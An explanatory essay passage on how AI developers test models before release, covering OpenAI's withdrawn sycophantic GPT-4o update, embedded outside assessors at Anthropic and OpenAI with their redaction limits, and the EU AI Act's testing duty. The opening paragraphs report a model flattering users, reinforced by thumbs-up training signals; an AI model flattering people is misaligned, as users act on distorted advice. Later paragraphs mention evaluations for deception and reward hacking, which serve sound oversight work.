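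The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease alone. It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train the model. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model would score well in both training and the trial.

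By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Around that time 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the faulty model. Withdrawing the update could not undo anything they had already done on the model's advice.

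Before the withdrawal, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the withdrawal, it said that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could also stop a release, even if the metrics were good and the evidence came from testers' impressions. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early.

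The new rule is sensible, but hard to apply. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt that way about most updates, blocking each one would stop most releases. When testers feel a vague unease, it might be better to delay the release briefly while someone turns the concern into a specific test. In this case, a few hundred conversations with users who were angry or mistaken would probably have revealed the problem.

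### Outside checks

A company that tests its own product also decides what to do about the results, and outsiders usually see only what it publishes. In late 2026, two leading developers began letting independent assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six assessors publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

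A company's power to redact can limit what readers are able to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know they have to take much of the argument on trust.

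On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

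That restriction matters because a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses risks from earlier versions that a company uses internally. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

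These arrangements are voluntary, and the terms that Transluce describes give it no power to stop a release. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under the timetable passed in 2024, the duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers for breaking it followed a year later. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, and this duty normally falls on the model's developer, so the pharmacy would still have to test its own assistant and decide for itself when to launch.
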